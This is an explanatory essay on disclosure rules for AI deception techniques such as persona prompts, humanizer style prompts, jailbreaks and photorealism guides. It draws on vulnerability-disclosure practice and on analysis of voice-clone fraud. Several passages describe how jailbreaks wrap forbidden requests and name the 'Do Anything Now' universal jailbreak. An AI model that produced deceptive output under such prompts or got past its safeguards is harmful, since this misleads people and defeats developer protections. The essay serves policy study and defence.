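# Should techniques that make AI output more deceptive be published? Disclosure rules for prompts, jailbreaks and photorealism guides

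## What counts as a deception technique, and who publishes them

People who use generative AI models, which write text or make images on request, often share advice on getting better results. Some of that advice describes *deception techniques*, which are reusable prompts, settings or procedures that make an existing model's output more likely to mislead people. The term does not cover the model itself. The same chatbot may be recognizable as a machine within a few messages under one set of instructions and pass for a person under another.

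A deception technique is information, so anyone who has it can copy it for free, and its author cannot take it back. Computer security practitioners have long had the same problem with software flaws. Their custom is that whoever finds a flaw tells those who can fix it before telling the public. Whether that custom suits deception techniques depends largely on the technique.

### Three kinds of technique

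A *persona prompt* tells a chatbot to write as a particular human character would. The best-known example comes from the Turing test, proposed by Alan Turing in 1950, in which a judge chats with a person and a machine and must say which is which. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), judges talked for five minutes with a human and a chatbot side by side. With a persona prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 convinced judges that it was the human 73% of the time, about twice as often as without one. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Benjamin Bergen attributed the result to the chatbots' humanlike mistakes rather than any show of knowledge.

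*Style prompts* have the narrower aim of removing *tells*, the features that show a text was written by AI. Wikipedia's volunteer editors keep a public list of tells, including generic phrasing, inflated claims of importance and a promotional tone. According to Tech Brew's *AI can write fast, but sounding human is harder* (2026), a plug-in called Humanizer uses that list to show Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, what to avoid.

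A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained or filtered it to refuse. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a briefing by Ben Hayum for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes the usual form, in which the user surrounds a forbidden request with text that gets the model to answer it. Hayum's example is "Do Anything Now", from the early days of ChatGPT. The same added text worked on questions about hacking, weapons and prohibited sexual content, which makes it a *universal* jailbreak. A narrow jailbreak works on only one or a few requests.

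Even the report of a narrow jailbreak can have large effects. In June 2026, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and other companies had jailbroken Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released days before, and had apparently extracted information useful for cyberattacks. The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from the model, and Anthropic cut off all public access. Anthropic described the flaw as potentially narrow.

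A jailbreak counts as a deception technique when it gets a model to make something deceptive that it would otherwise refuse to make, such as a fraudulent letter or a forged picture. Many jailbreaks, such as those that extract instructions for a weapon, deceive no one. They still matter to the argument because much of the existing debate about disclosure in AI concerns them.

A *photorealism guide* explains how to make generated images look like photographs. OpenAI publishes such advice in its ordinary documentation, where the *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* covers how to describe a photograph so that the model renders it convincingly. Its worked example is a candid shot of an invented elderly sailor adjusting a net while his dog sits on the deck. Whether the picture deceives anyone depends on how the person who posts it captions it.

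### Defeating a safeguard, or using the model as intended

Techniques are hard to classify by form, because a persona prompt can also be a jailbreak. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026), a study of how chatbots could help someone conduct surveillance, lists adopting an unrestricted persona among the recurring strategies in jailbreak communities. A technique counts as a jailbreak if it gets past a safeguard the developer added to stop it.

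A jailbreak counts as a deception technique. It gets an answer from a model that the developer trained to refuse, and may also get past separate filters that screen requests and answers. The developer will usually want to hear about it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually put a fix in place once they learn of a jailbreak. Both work in AI safety, Gleave as head of the testing organisation FAR.AI, and they want jailbreaks reported through channels like those software companies already run for security flaws.

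An ordinary persona prompt or photorealism guide doesn't bypass any safeguards. Developers build chatbots to take on a role or tone on request, and they advertise the realism of their image models. Google's *How to prompt Gemini 2.5 Flash Image Generation for the best results*, a guide for programmers, lists photorealistic scenes first among the kinds of image it covers. OpenAI's own manual explains that its image model can produce convincing photographs, so a warning about this would tell the company nothing new.

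The boundary between jailbreaks and other techniques is sometimes unclear. Developers' terms of use commonly forbid fraud, so a swindler who runs a persona prompt breaks the rules, but only because of the swindler's purpose, and a novelist could run the same prompt without breaking any. A technique can also become a jailbreak without changing itself, because the model changes. Suppose a company trained its chatbot to always admit to being an AI when a user sincerely asks. A prompt that got the chatbot to deny it would be a jailbreak after that training but would have defeated no safeguard before it. The classification therefore applies to a given technique on a given model at a given time.

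### Who publishes, and why

Researchers publish techniques because the technique is often what they are studying. A reader cannot properly check a finding about persona prompts without knowing what the prompt said. Jones and Bergen also hoped to improve public understanding of what these systems can do and what safeguards society may need, they told UC San Diego. Bergen added that the models have the ability to appear human, but perhaps less ability to work out what appearing human would take. If that is right, part of the skill is in the instructions, and publishing them passes that part on.

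Hobbyists probably publish the most jailbreaks. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* cites an earlier count of 131 jailbreak communities on platforms such as Reddit and Discord. OpenAI and Anthropic pay outsiders for certain jailbreaks through bounty programmes, but participants must sign non-disclosure agreements. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that many jailbreakers choose to post on X rather than keep their findings secret indefinitely, and they expect others to publish for attention, in retaliation, or to force a quick fix.

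Style prompts can also reach people through products that include them. Siqi Chen wrote *Humanizer* and released it under a licence that lets anyone copy and adapt it. The documentation for Hermes Agent, an AI agent from Nous Research, reproduces *Humanizer* in full and lists it among the skills installed by default, so users get the technique without looking for it.

Model developers publish because customers who get good results keep paying. Google Cloud staff say they spent weeks testing the company's image models and wrote their guide to share what they learned. Journalists publish because readers want the help. Fast Company (2025) ran tips on using Wikipedia's list to make business copy, emails and social media posts sound less robotic.

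The Decoder reports that WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of Wikipedia volunteers, wrote that list to help editors recognise AI-generated material, which the group has tracked in the encyclopedia since late 2023. The volunteers caution that human writers use the same phrasing and that editors should look for several signs together. Chen and Fast Company both found the basis for a style prompt in this detection guide, so someone can publish most of a deception technique without meaning to.

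Many readers of this material do not want to fool anyone, or want to do so only in ways the audience has agreed to. A film director can try out a period scene before paying for sets and extras. One of OpenAI's own examples is a photorealistic crowd in Bethel, New York, in August 1969, the place and month of the Woodstock festival. A game studio needs an innkeeper who talks like an innkeeper, not an AI assistant. Someone who cannot speak and writes messages with AI help may want the messages to sound human, and preferably like their own words. Nursing students can practise on a simulated patient who hesitates, forgets things and changes the subject. These users want the same realism that a deceiver wants, so a rule that kept a technique from deceivers would usually keep it from them as well.

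### The vocabulary of disclosure, from one software flaw

The terms that security specialists use are easiest to learn from a hypothetical case. A company sells an appointment program that several thousand dental practices run on their own computers. A patient who tests software for a living logs in to move an appointment and notices that changing a number in the page's address brings up another patient's record.

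She has found a *vulnerability*, which CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) defines as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. (CERT/CC, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, has handled reports of software flaws since 1988.) Because the policy can be implicit, the flaw counts even if nobody at the dental practice has written down that patients may not read each other's files.

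To confirm the flaw, the tester writes a few lines of code that fetch a record by this trick. Specialists call a working program that uses a vulnerability *exploit code*, or a proof of concept when its only purpose is to show that the flaw is real. She opens a second account in her own name and fetches only that account's record. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote with partner agencies in several countries, recommends that testers exploit a flaw only as far as they must to confirm it.

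Next she writes privately to the company. Its engineers reproduce the problem, and the two sides agree on an *embargo*, under which she will say nothing in public for sixty days. CERT/CC's *Choosing a Disclosure Policy* gives 45 to 90 days as the normal range and advises both sides to treat any stated period as an opening position in a negotiation. During the embargo the engineers write a *patch*, an update that corrects the fault. Each practice's records stay exposed until it installs the patch.

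On the sixtieth day the tester and the company publish a joint notice that describes the flaw and tells practices where to get the patch. They publish because busy offices put off updates without a reason to hurry. Vendors sometimes fix a flaw without mentioning it, and CERT/CC's *Public Awareness* warns that customers are far less likely to install these silent fixes. The notice leaves out the exploit code, which would mostly help thieves break into practices that have not yet updated. This sequence of private report, agreed delay, repair and publication is called *coordinated disclosure*.

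The tester could instead have chosen *full disclosure* and posted everything on the first day, including exploit code, perhaps without warning the company. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* lists the reasons people give for doing this. Customers learn the full extent of the risk and can press the company to act, and other researchers can confirm the finding. But until the patch arrives, every thief who reads the post has a working tool. She could also have chosen *limited disclosure* and published a warning without the technical details, or she could have told no one.

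Embargoes can also fail. If the company learned that thieves were already stealing records through the flaw, both sides would have good reason to publish early. CISA and its partners add that a long embargo may not reduce risk, because attackers may find the flaw independently, and that each additional party told about it makes a leak more likely.

### What a disclosure rule has to settle

CERT/CC observes that disputes over cases like the dental program tend to be about when to publish, how much detail to include and who should receive it. A rule for deception techniques would have to settle those questions and how to enforce the rule, as well as the more basic question of whether to publish at all. For software, CERT/CC generally favours publishing, with provisional exceptions where exploitation could endanger lives.

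For the dental program, the author first tells the company that wrote it, and for a jailbreak, the model's developer. It is not obvious whom to tell about a persona prompt that works on most chatbots and breaks none of their rules. CERT/CC met a similar difficulty when it published a notice about a weakness in every classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) trained by gradient descent, the standard method for neural networks. No single vendor owned the method, and its inventors could not have repaired the products built on it.

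An embargo on publication normally lasts until a patch is released. If no patch is coming, whoever writes the disclosure rule has to say what the delay is for and what would end it.

The dental notice could describe the flaw and omit the code because the two were separate. A prompt's text is itself the working tool, so an author must choose between printing it and describing what it achieves. CERT/CC's minimum for software is enough information for the recipient to act on, which assumes there is something the recipient can do.

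CERT/CC states that its guide is not a standard and claims no authority to impose it. The dental tester kept quiet for sixty days because she had agreed to, and participants in the AI companies' bounty programmes do so because they have signed a contract. A hobbyist who posts a prompt on Discord has agreed to nothing, so the platform or the law would have to enforce any rule covering that post.

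## How vulnerability disclosure works in computer security

In the dental example, the company answered the tester and fixed the fault before the sixty days ran out. Disclosure rules matter most when a company answers late or not at all. Security specialists have argued for decades about how long to wait for such a company and how much to publish afterwards, and researchers have measured some of the consequences.

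### From discovery to exploit code

People find flaws by reading a program's code, feeding it strange inputs until it fails and, increasingly, using an AI model to search for them. Attackers search the same programs, so one of them may already have found the same flaw.

The finder reports the flaw privately to the *vendor*, the company that makes the software, or to its *maintainers*, the people (often volunteers) who look after a free program. A finder who cannot reach them can turn to a coordinator, such as CERT/CC. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC forwards reports to vendors as soon as it practically can and shares them early with trusted outsiders who can contribute to a solution, sometimes including operators of critical infrastructure. The vendor or maintainers then have to confirm that the flaw is real and decide how urgent it is.

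CERT/CC typically counts the embargo from the day it first tries to contact the vendor, so a company gains no time by ignoring the message. If the vendor doesn't respond, CERT/CC tries to warn *downstream vendors*, which build the faulty code into their own products. It then sends the vendor a reminder and publishes the vulnerability.

A patch repairs a flaw but also reveals it, because anyone can compare the program before and after the update and see which lines changed. Google's Project Zero team looks for flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. The team says in its FAQ (Project Zero, 2019) that it has seen attackers make this comparison and quickly work out the full details, even when the vendor and the researcher withhold them.

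An *advisory* is the public notice of a flaw. It normally carries a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a shared catalogue so that everyone can refer to it by the same name. CERT/CC also publishes the vendor's statement, even if the vendor disputes the assessment.

Exploit code may appear with the advisory, months later or never. CERT/CC declined to publish exploit code when it adopted its present deadline in 2000, Government Technology reported at the time. Project Zero publishes proof-of-concept code, arguing that it helps network administrators decide which patches to install first and helps security specialists detect attacks.

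### Current time limits

CERT/CC discloses a vulnerability to the public 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. It shortens this period when it has evidence that attackers are using the flaw or when the threat is especially serious, and lengthens it when the fix requires changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system.

Project Zero changed its disclosure rule on 13 November 2026. Since 2021 it had given vendors 90 days to patch a flaw, plus 30 days for users to install the patch before it published the details. The new rule sets a single period of 90 days from the report, which falls to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028 (Silvanovich, 2026, *Policy and Disclosure*). Project Zero will publish on schedule without first deciding whether the vendor has fixed the flaw.

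Project Zero publishes earlier if the vendor asks or if someone else has already made the details public. For flaws under active attack, it follows Google's company-wide seven-day rule. Seven days may be too short to write a patch, but a vendor can use that time to tell customers how to protect themselves, for example by switching off the affected feature.

Anthropic, which also uses its own models to find software flaws, is shortening its disclosure deadlines too. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets out the deadlines for flaws the company reports from January 2027.

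| Publisher | Normal limit | Publishes earlier | Publishes later |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Active attacks; especially serious threats | Changes to standards or core operating-system components |
| Project Zero | 90 days; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | Active attacks (7 days); details already public; vendor's request | Rare exceptions, such as some hardware flaws |
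| Anthropic, from 1 January 2027 | 30 days for high and critical severity; 45 for the rest | Active attacks (7 days) | Critical infrastructure; changes to a specification |

Both companies attribute the change to AI. Silvanovich writes that attackers with language models can turn a patch into a working attack so fast that defenders should assume no delay. The extra 30 days therefore protected nobody and created a false sense of secrecy. Project Zero is phasing in the shorter limits because vendors warned that an immediate cut would expose flaws while they were still learning to fix them quickly. Some vendors might also have stopped trying to meet a deadline they knew they would miss.

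### The argument over full disclosure

Before October 2000, CERT/CC did not publish flaws that vendors had left unfixed. Some well-known bug hunters gave companies only a few hours' notice before publishing, according to a report that Information Security News circulated that month. CERT/CC (2000) announced the 45-day limit on Bugtraq, a mailing list where researchers posted flaws.

CERT/CC defends its disclosure deadline against people who want immediate publication and people who want silence until a patch exists. It argues that announcing a flaw nobody is yet exploiting may not serve public safety, but that if no responsible body publishes, people who find flaws will often do so themselves to force the vendor to act.

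Google's researchers reached a similar position through experience. For more than a decade before Project Zero, they let vendors decide when to publish flaws. Project Zero calls only that arrangement "coordinated disclosure", though the term usually has a broader meaning. Many fixes took over six months, and some flaws were never fixed. Waiting was reasonable only if nobody else knew about a flaw, and the researchers kept seeing evidence that attackers had found the same ones.

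The main objection to a fixed deadline is that it sometimes helps attackers before users can defend themselves. Project Zero replied that its reports gave attackers very little. It argued that a typical report describes only one of several flaws an attacker would need to combine, and that anyone skilled enough to build the rest of the attack could usually have found another way in. It was claiming that the *marginal uplift* of its reports, meaning what they added to what attackers would have achieved anyway, was close to zero.

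That claim depended on how much skilled work it took to turn a report into an attack, and according to Silvanovich, language models now do much of that work. Publishing an unfixed flaw has therefore become more dangerous, but so has keeping quiet, since the same models help attackers find the flaw themselves. Project Zero judges that the second effect outweighs the first, though it still sees some short-term benefit in delay.

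### Whether disclosure speeds up patches, and attacks

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) is the best-known measurement of how vendors respond to disclosure. It used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the website that hosted Bugtraq, to estimate the chance that a vendor would release a patch at a given moment, if it had not already done so, before and after the public learned of the flaw. In the 2010 journal version, disclosure raised that chance nearly two and a half times. The 2006 version estimated that immediate disclosure led vendors to release patches almost 29 days sooner.

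Vendors also moved faster on severe flaws, and more slowly on flaws that CERT/CC had not handled. Severity complicates the comparison, because finders may publish minor flaws at once and report dangerous ones privately. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software data, plotted the team's figures for 2001 to 2003 without adjusting for such differences, and the plot did not support the popular belief that publicity hurries vendors. The reliability of the estimate by Arora and colleagues therefore depends on how well they adjusted for these differences.

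Project Zero's record offers a second kind of evidence. By July 2025, vendors had fixed within the deadline 95.5% of the 2,131 flaws it had reported, and one vendor's responses became 40% faster over seven years. But there was no comparison group, and vendors told the team that they sometimes handled its reports ahead of other people's, so some of the speed may have come from delaying work on flaws reported without a deadline.

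For *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş searched records from 11 million computers and identified 18 flaws that attackers had used before the public knew of them. These secret attacks lasted 312 days on average, so keeping the flaws unpublished had not protected the early victims. After the flaws became public, however, the number of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

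In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham came closer to testing the choice a finder faces by comparing flaws disclosed in full with flaws disclosed through limited channels. Full disclosure made attacks start sooner and reach more targets, but it did not change their total volume. The effect was larger when many other flaws were appearing at the same time, perhaps because defenders were too busy to respond.

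Releasing a patch can set off attacks. Ashish Arora, Anand Nandkumar and Rahul Telang (2006) found that attacks spiked after vendors patched flaws the public had not known about, and fell after vendors patched flaws that were already public.

There is less evidence on exploit code alone. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes an industry study of 15 months of data. Attackers exploited flaws faster than defenders patched them in about nine of those months, and defenders were ahead in the rest. The researchers concluded that the timing of exploit code could favor either side. Monthly totals cannot show how many attacks would have happened without the code.

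### The backlog of 2026

People who set disclosure deadlines assume that the recipient can act on a report in time. In 2026 AI models began finding flaws faster than people could check them. By early November the CVE catalogue had gained 93,450 entries that year, according to the security firm VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, gives selected organisations access to its strongest models to look for security flaws. Anthropic also uses the models on open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, and keeps a public ledger of what it finds. According to VulnCheck's analysis of the ledger, reported by Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 217 of the 5,276 distinct, valid flaws were labelled "fixed". Another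 4,866 had been reported to maintainers but not labelled fixed, and Anthropic had not yet reported the remaining 193.

VulnCheck's figure makes the record look worse than it is. Anthropic's dashboard lists 5,087 reported flaws in 680 projects and 629 patches. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, found that VulnCheck's figure differs because the 629 include patches from maintainers who never answered the report. Some of the unpatched flaws may also be recent reports, since Anthropic added more than half of the ledger's entries after early September. Even by Anthropic's larger count, about seven in eight reported flaws had no patch.

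Checking the reports takes much of the time. Anthropic had people review only about 6,000 of its first 29,000 candidates, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), and it now sends some reports unchecked to maintainers who ask for them. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a free program that many other products use to transfer data. He examined 34 of the 45 reports he received and concluded that 19 described no vulnerability and six described real but minor ones. In late October curl stopped accepting private reports of low- and medium-severity flaws, so finders now have to post them publicly, Cornelißen reports. Those flaws no longer have an embargo because the maintainers lacked the capacity to run one.

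In November, Anthropic acknowledged that some serious flaws had passed its own 90-day disclosure deadline without being published, and it gave the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days.

VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4% of flaws, the French technology site Clubic reported in November 2026. VulnCheck found two exploited flaws among the 442 catalogued flaws that it credits to Anthropic. An unfixed flaw is therefore usually harmless in practice. But maintainers have difficulty telling in advance which flaws attackers will exploit, and a public report on every flaw gives attackers more to choose from.

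### Master keys

Some flaws will never get a patch. Many office buildings use master-keyed locks, in which each tenant's key opens one door and the caretaker's key opens all of them. Matt Blaze, a computer scientist then at AT&T Labs, studied these locks as if they were a computer system. In *Cryptology and Physical Security: Rights Amplification in Master-Keyed Mechanical Locks* (2003), he showed that a person with one ordinary key and access to its lock could make a master key for the whole building. This took a few blank keys and a metal file but no special skill, and nothing the person did at the door would look suspicious.

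Locksmiths were furious because their trade traditionally shares methods like the one Blaze published only among its members, and the locks were already in doors all over the country. Building owners would have to pay someone to visit each door, whereas a software company can send a repair to every customer overnight. The countermeasures Blaze described offered only limited protection in some circumstances.

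Blaze answered in a 2003 essay, *Keep It Secret, Stupid!* He wrote that he could not have been the first to notice the trick and that colleagues remembered it from their student days. Readers had found internet postings up to 15 years old that explained how to make master keys. He argued that secrecy had not stopped people with a reason to learn the trick from learning it, while building owners went on trusting their locks.

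Both sides had a point. Blaze almost certainly taught the method to some people who would never have come across it, because a paper that newspapers write about reaches more people than folklore among students and burglars. But an owner who reads the paper can act without a patch, for instance by taking the room with the payroll records off the master key. Owners could not make that choice while only locksmiths and intruders knew the method.

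### Flaws in cryptography

In 2026, AI models found weaknesses in cryptography that can be fixed, but the fix takes years to install. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote that their researchers had separately discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so no single vendor can correct them. Users have to move to the *post-quantum* standards that the US standards agency NIST adopted to withstand future quantum computers. These standards rest on different mathematics and do not share the flaws.

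Each website, bank and device maker has to migrate its own systems. The two companies had planned to finish their own migration several years from now and have brought it forward to the first half of 2027. A late migration does not protect secrets that someone has already recorded from the network, and those secrets may stay valuable for years.

The companies reported their findings to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They published the warning but withheld the methods, with no date for releasing them. This limited disclosure hinders defenders. Because the statement names no affected algorithm, engineers cannot tell which systems to replace first, and outside cryptographers cannot check how serious the weaknesses are. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that official notices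 on 2 December also seemed to conflict. Three federal bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat, while the National Security Agency, in a separate notice, called the discoveries "a significant threat".

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on cryptography, argued that week for careful disclosure and against slowing the research. She wrote that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Her argument supports warning people early, since others may already be close to the same result. It gives less support to publishing the method, because defenders can start replacing the old cryptography without knowing exactly how it fails. Withholding the details makes sense as long as it keeps attackers behind the migration, but the two companies' own account of independent discovery suggests that this may not be long.

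### When publication helps defenders

Publishing a flaw helps defenders most when somebody can repair it. If a vendor refuses to, Project Zero publishes the details immediately, along with its own assessment of the refusal, because there is no longer a repair to wait for. Readers can then at least protect themselves or stop using the product. If they can do neither, publication informs attackers without helping anyone else.

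A patch also has to be complete, because attackers who read it can look for the routes it left open. For *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two AI models to repair six serious flaws under varied instructions. The models seldom blocked every known attack without breaking something else, and often fixed only some of the vulnerable code. The researchers began in May 2026, and later models may do better. For now, a maintainer who clears a backlog with automatic patches may be showing attackers where to find the remaining flaws.

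A complete repair protects only the people who install it. Phones and browsers update automatically, but hospital equipment may wait months for an engineer. Anthropic's new policy allows for this by letting the company negotiate a longer timetable for critical infrastructure. Master-keyed locks are the extreme case, since each repair costs about as much as the last. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, who compared disclosure across several fields in 2020, emphasize this difference between software and other fields.

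An embargo gains little time if others would soon find the flaw anyway, as CISA and its partners warn. Anthropic reports that, as models improve, other people are more often finding the same flaws it finds. VulnCheck found several entries in the company's ledger where the patch was older than Anthropic's report. In one case, another firm had already found and fixed the flaw, which was in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. In some of the other cases, the maintainers may have found the flaw themselves.

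When others find the same flaw independently, keeping it secret is useful for less time, but fixing it is no cheaper or faster. CERT/CC therefore publishes earlier when attackers already know about a flaw and later when the fix requires rewriting a standard. For the cryptographic weaknesses, there may be reasons for both earlier and later publication.

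## Why people are harder to protect than software

Master-keyed locks are hard to fix because somebody has to visit every door. Deception techniques are harder to defend against because there are more people than doors, and people can't be updated like software. People also have good reason to keep some of the habits that deceivers exploit, such as trusting a familiar voice.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) base a warning to AI researchers on this difference. Many in the field had borrowed arguments for openness from computer security, and Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether those arguments hold when the weakness is social. They consider only whether publishing a piece of research does more to help people misuse it or to help others prevent the misuse. They leave out every other benefit of publication, such as scientific progress, so an unfavourable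 answer is not a complete case for secrecy.

### What attackers and defenders gain

Attackers gain nothing from a publication if they would have had the knowledge anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe call this *counterfactual possession*. Attackers may discover a method independently and share it, which multiplies the effect of each discovery. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging this by the most capable adversary. A state running a disinformation campaign may employ researchers who could reproduce a published result, but many smaller groups have less talent and computing power.

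Attackers also have to read a publication, understand it and apply what they learn. Their success depends partly on how much of the information they need is in it. Defensive knowledge can help them too, since a description of how a detector works may make it easier to avoid.

Defenders, too, may already know about the problem or be unable to use what they read. For defenders, Shevlane and Dafoe also consider how many people will start working on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to get that solution to everyone who needs it. The greater the potential harm, the larger the net effect of publishing, whether good or bad.

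Publishing a software flaw generally helps protect users, since a patch can remove the flaw and reach them easily. Publishing uranium enrichment research in the 1960s was more dangerous, because a centrifuge design would have helped a country build a bomb but not a better bunker. Shevlane and Dafoe consider publishing AI research riskier than publishing software flaws, because AI systems can take the place of a person in a conversation, and society has few quick ways to change how people deal with each other. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will help misuse more than protection in a significant fraction of cases.

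The people who gain most from a publication can apply it but could not have discovered it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". If only a handful of scientists could have made the discovery, the zone extends up to include very capable people. Publishing exploit code extends it down to people who can run a program but could not write one.

Using a prompt takes less skill than using most exploit code, because the user only has to paste it into a chatbot. People with modest skill probably don't need a published prompt, since hobbyists find prompts by trial and error. Publishing a ready-made prompt therefore mostly helps the many people with little skill or patience.

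In *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) use voice cloning to show how a capability becomes a routine crime. Criminals first have to realise that a cloned voice would help them, then find someone who can make it work, and then see that it is profitable. A news story can give them the idea without describing any method, and Ovadya and Whittlestone call this an *attention hazard*. Free, easy-to-use software is a *product hazard* because it removes the need for skill.

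They also describe an *access ratchet*, in which a harmful tool becomes much harder to deal with once it is easy to use and profitable. The absence of misuse so far is therefore weak reassurance. Face2Face, a method for changing a person's expressions in live video, had existed for three years when they wrote, and they thought its harmful use was much less likely because nobody had turned it into an easy-to-use product.

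### A cloned voice asks for a payment

In November 2026 US prosecutors announced charges against three people over the alleged theft of about $129 million. According to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), the group emailed accounting staff in the chief executive's name about a confidential deal, then used AI on a phone or video call to mimic the executive's voice and sometimes face. The fake executive referred the employee to a fake lawyer, who gave instructions for wiring the money. Prosecutors have not proved any of this in court.

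If someone now published a guide to making an ordinary voice-cloning service sound convincing throughout a call like that, experienced fraudsters would probably gain little from it. Criminals had faked a chief executive's voice by 2019, so the idea is no secret, and a patient person can find good settings by trial and error. Members of a gang can also teach each other.

Less experienced fraudsters would find the guide easy to apply. Notebookcheck, a technology site, estimates that a voice clone able to last through a whole phone call needs something like ten to sixty seconds of clean speech, which many executives have already put online. But the commentator Brinsa points out in *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* that most of what made the alleged calls convincing did not come from AI. The group used nondisclosure agreements and the names of real lawyers, and one member had a handwritten script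 that included an answer for an employee who asked whether any colleagues knew about the deal.

Ovadya and Whittlestone had suggested asking whether a new capability would fit into an existing criminal routine. Phone fraud already had one, so the guide would most help crews who could talk a clerk into a payment but could not make a good voice clone.

Defenders would learn very little from publication. *Stop training staff to spot the fake* (Heaton, 2026) cites a survey by the research firm Gartner in which 41% of 297 senior security leaders said their organisations had seen fake audio used on a staff call in the past year. Most of these organisations were large, and small firms may be less aware of the danger. Still, Shevlane and Dafoe observe that a warning is redundant when everyone can already see how a technology could be misused.

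Banks, phone companies and the makers of voice-cloning services all have engineers who could work on the problem, so the main difficulty is finding something for them to repair. People treat the sound of a voice as strong evidence of who is speaking, and they are usually right. This habit lets colleagues and relatives deal with each other without paperwork. Engineers can't remove it as they would a faulty line of code, and few people would want them to.

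Reliably detecting fakes would get around the problem, but people are bad at it. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (Ashraf, 2026) cites a meta-analysis that put people's accuracy at spotting deepfakes at about 55.5%, barely better than chance. Software may do better, but Shevlane and Dafoe note that someone would have to monitor calls, pay for the computing and put up with false alarms about ordinary conversations. Any other defence has to reach each accounts department and each family separately.

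### Whether the public can act on an alarm

Supporters of publication reply that people don't prepare for attacks they have never heard of. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, argued in 2019 that researchers needed access to text-generating models to expose and guard against malicious uses. Grover's developers defended releasing the model, which writes fake news, on similar grounds. Others thought it would be enough to "warn society" that more of what people read might be fake.

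Shevlane and Dafoe ask what people are supposed to do with such a warning. Someone who cannot tell real messages from fake ones can only become more suspicious of all of them, including the real ones. The case for letting users decide for themselves is weaker when they have no good option.

Distrust of genuine material was already causing trouble when Ovadya and Whittlestone wrote. They cite people who used claims of video fakery to justify a coup in Gabon and to clear a cabinet minister in Malaysia of blame. People needed only to know that the technology existed to make these claims, so withholding a guide would not have prevented them.

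In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) tested how well people can tell AI voices from human ones in phone scams. They played 16 short scam messages to 22 listeners. Human speakers had recorded eight of them, and a commercial AI service had produced the other eight from the same scripts. Listeners judged correctly 37.5% of the time, worse than guessing. Most took six of the eight AI recordings for human, and most took five of the eight human recordings for AI.

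The experiment was small, and the AI voices did not imitate anyone the listeners knew. The human speakers were also reading scams, so doubting them would have done no harm in real life. The result shows that suspicious listeners are bad at judging which voices to doubt, but the experiment did not measure how often a warning makes them hang up on an honest caller.

A general distrust of voices would hurt some people more than others. Several of the blind and low-vision people in *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), a study of identity checks in government services, used the telephone as their main accessible way to deal with the US Social Security Administration. One participant said that visual checks exclude them and that voice may now be the channel most open to AI fraud.

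Keeping quiet about a threat can also do harm. Ovadya and Whittlestone point out that phone companies may not bother to stop callers from faking their numbers until the public is worried. A public warning can therefore be useful even if most people who hear it can do nothing, provided it prompts the few organisations that can help to act. A notice to phone companies about faked numbers would not need to explain how to improve a cloned voice.

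### Checking the request instead of the voice

Shevlane and Dafoe accept that an institution or a change in behaviour can sometimes counter a misuse when technology cannot. In the best-known example, an employee gets an urgent payment request by phone, apparently from an executive, then hangs up and calls the executive on a number the company already holds. The fraudster controls the incoming call and may have faked the number displayed, but the outgoing call goes to the real executive, so the employee does not have to decide whether the first voice was genuine.

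Ashraf recommends this kind of check and a second person's approval for payments. Heaton reports similar advice from Gartner, which says companies should stop training staff to spot fakes and should instead make verification a normal step for any request with serious consequences.

Some evidence suggests that detection was the wrong target. *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers* reports how 4,100 people responded to scam calls by six leading AI voice models. With the most successful approach, 36% of participants would or might have fallen for the scam. The caller's persuasiveness was the best predictor of compliance, whether or not participants thought the caller was a machine. Someone who recognises an AI voice may still do what it asks, so a rule about payments protects people in cases where recognising the voice would not.

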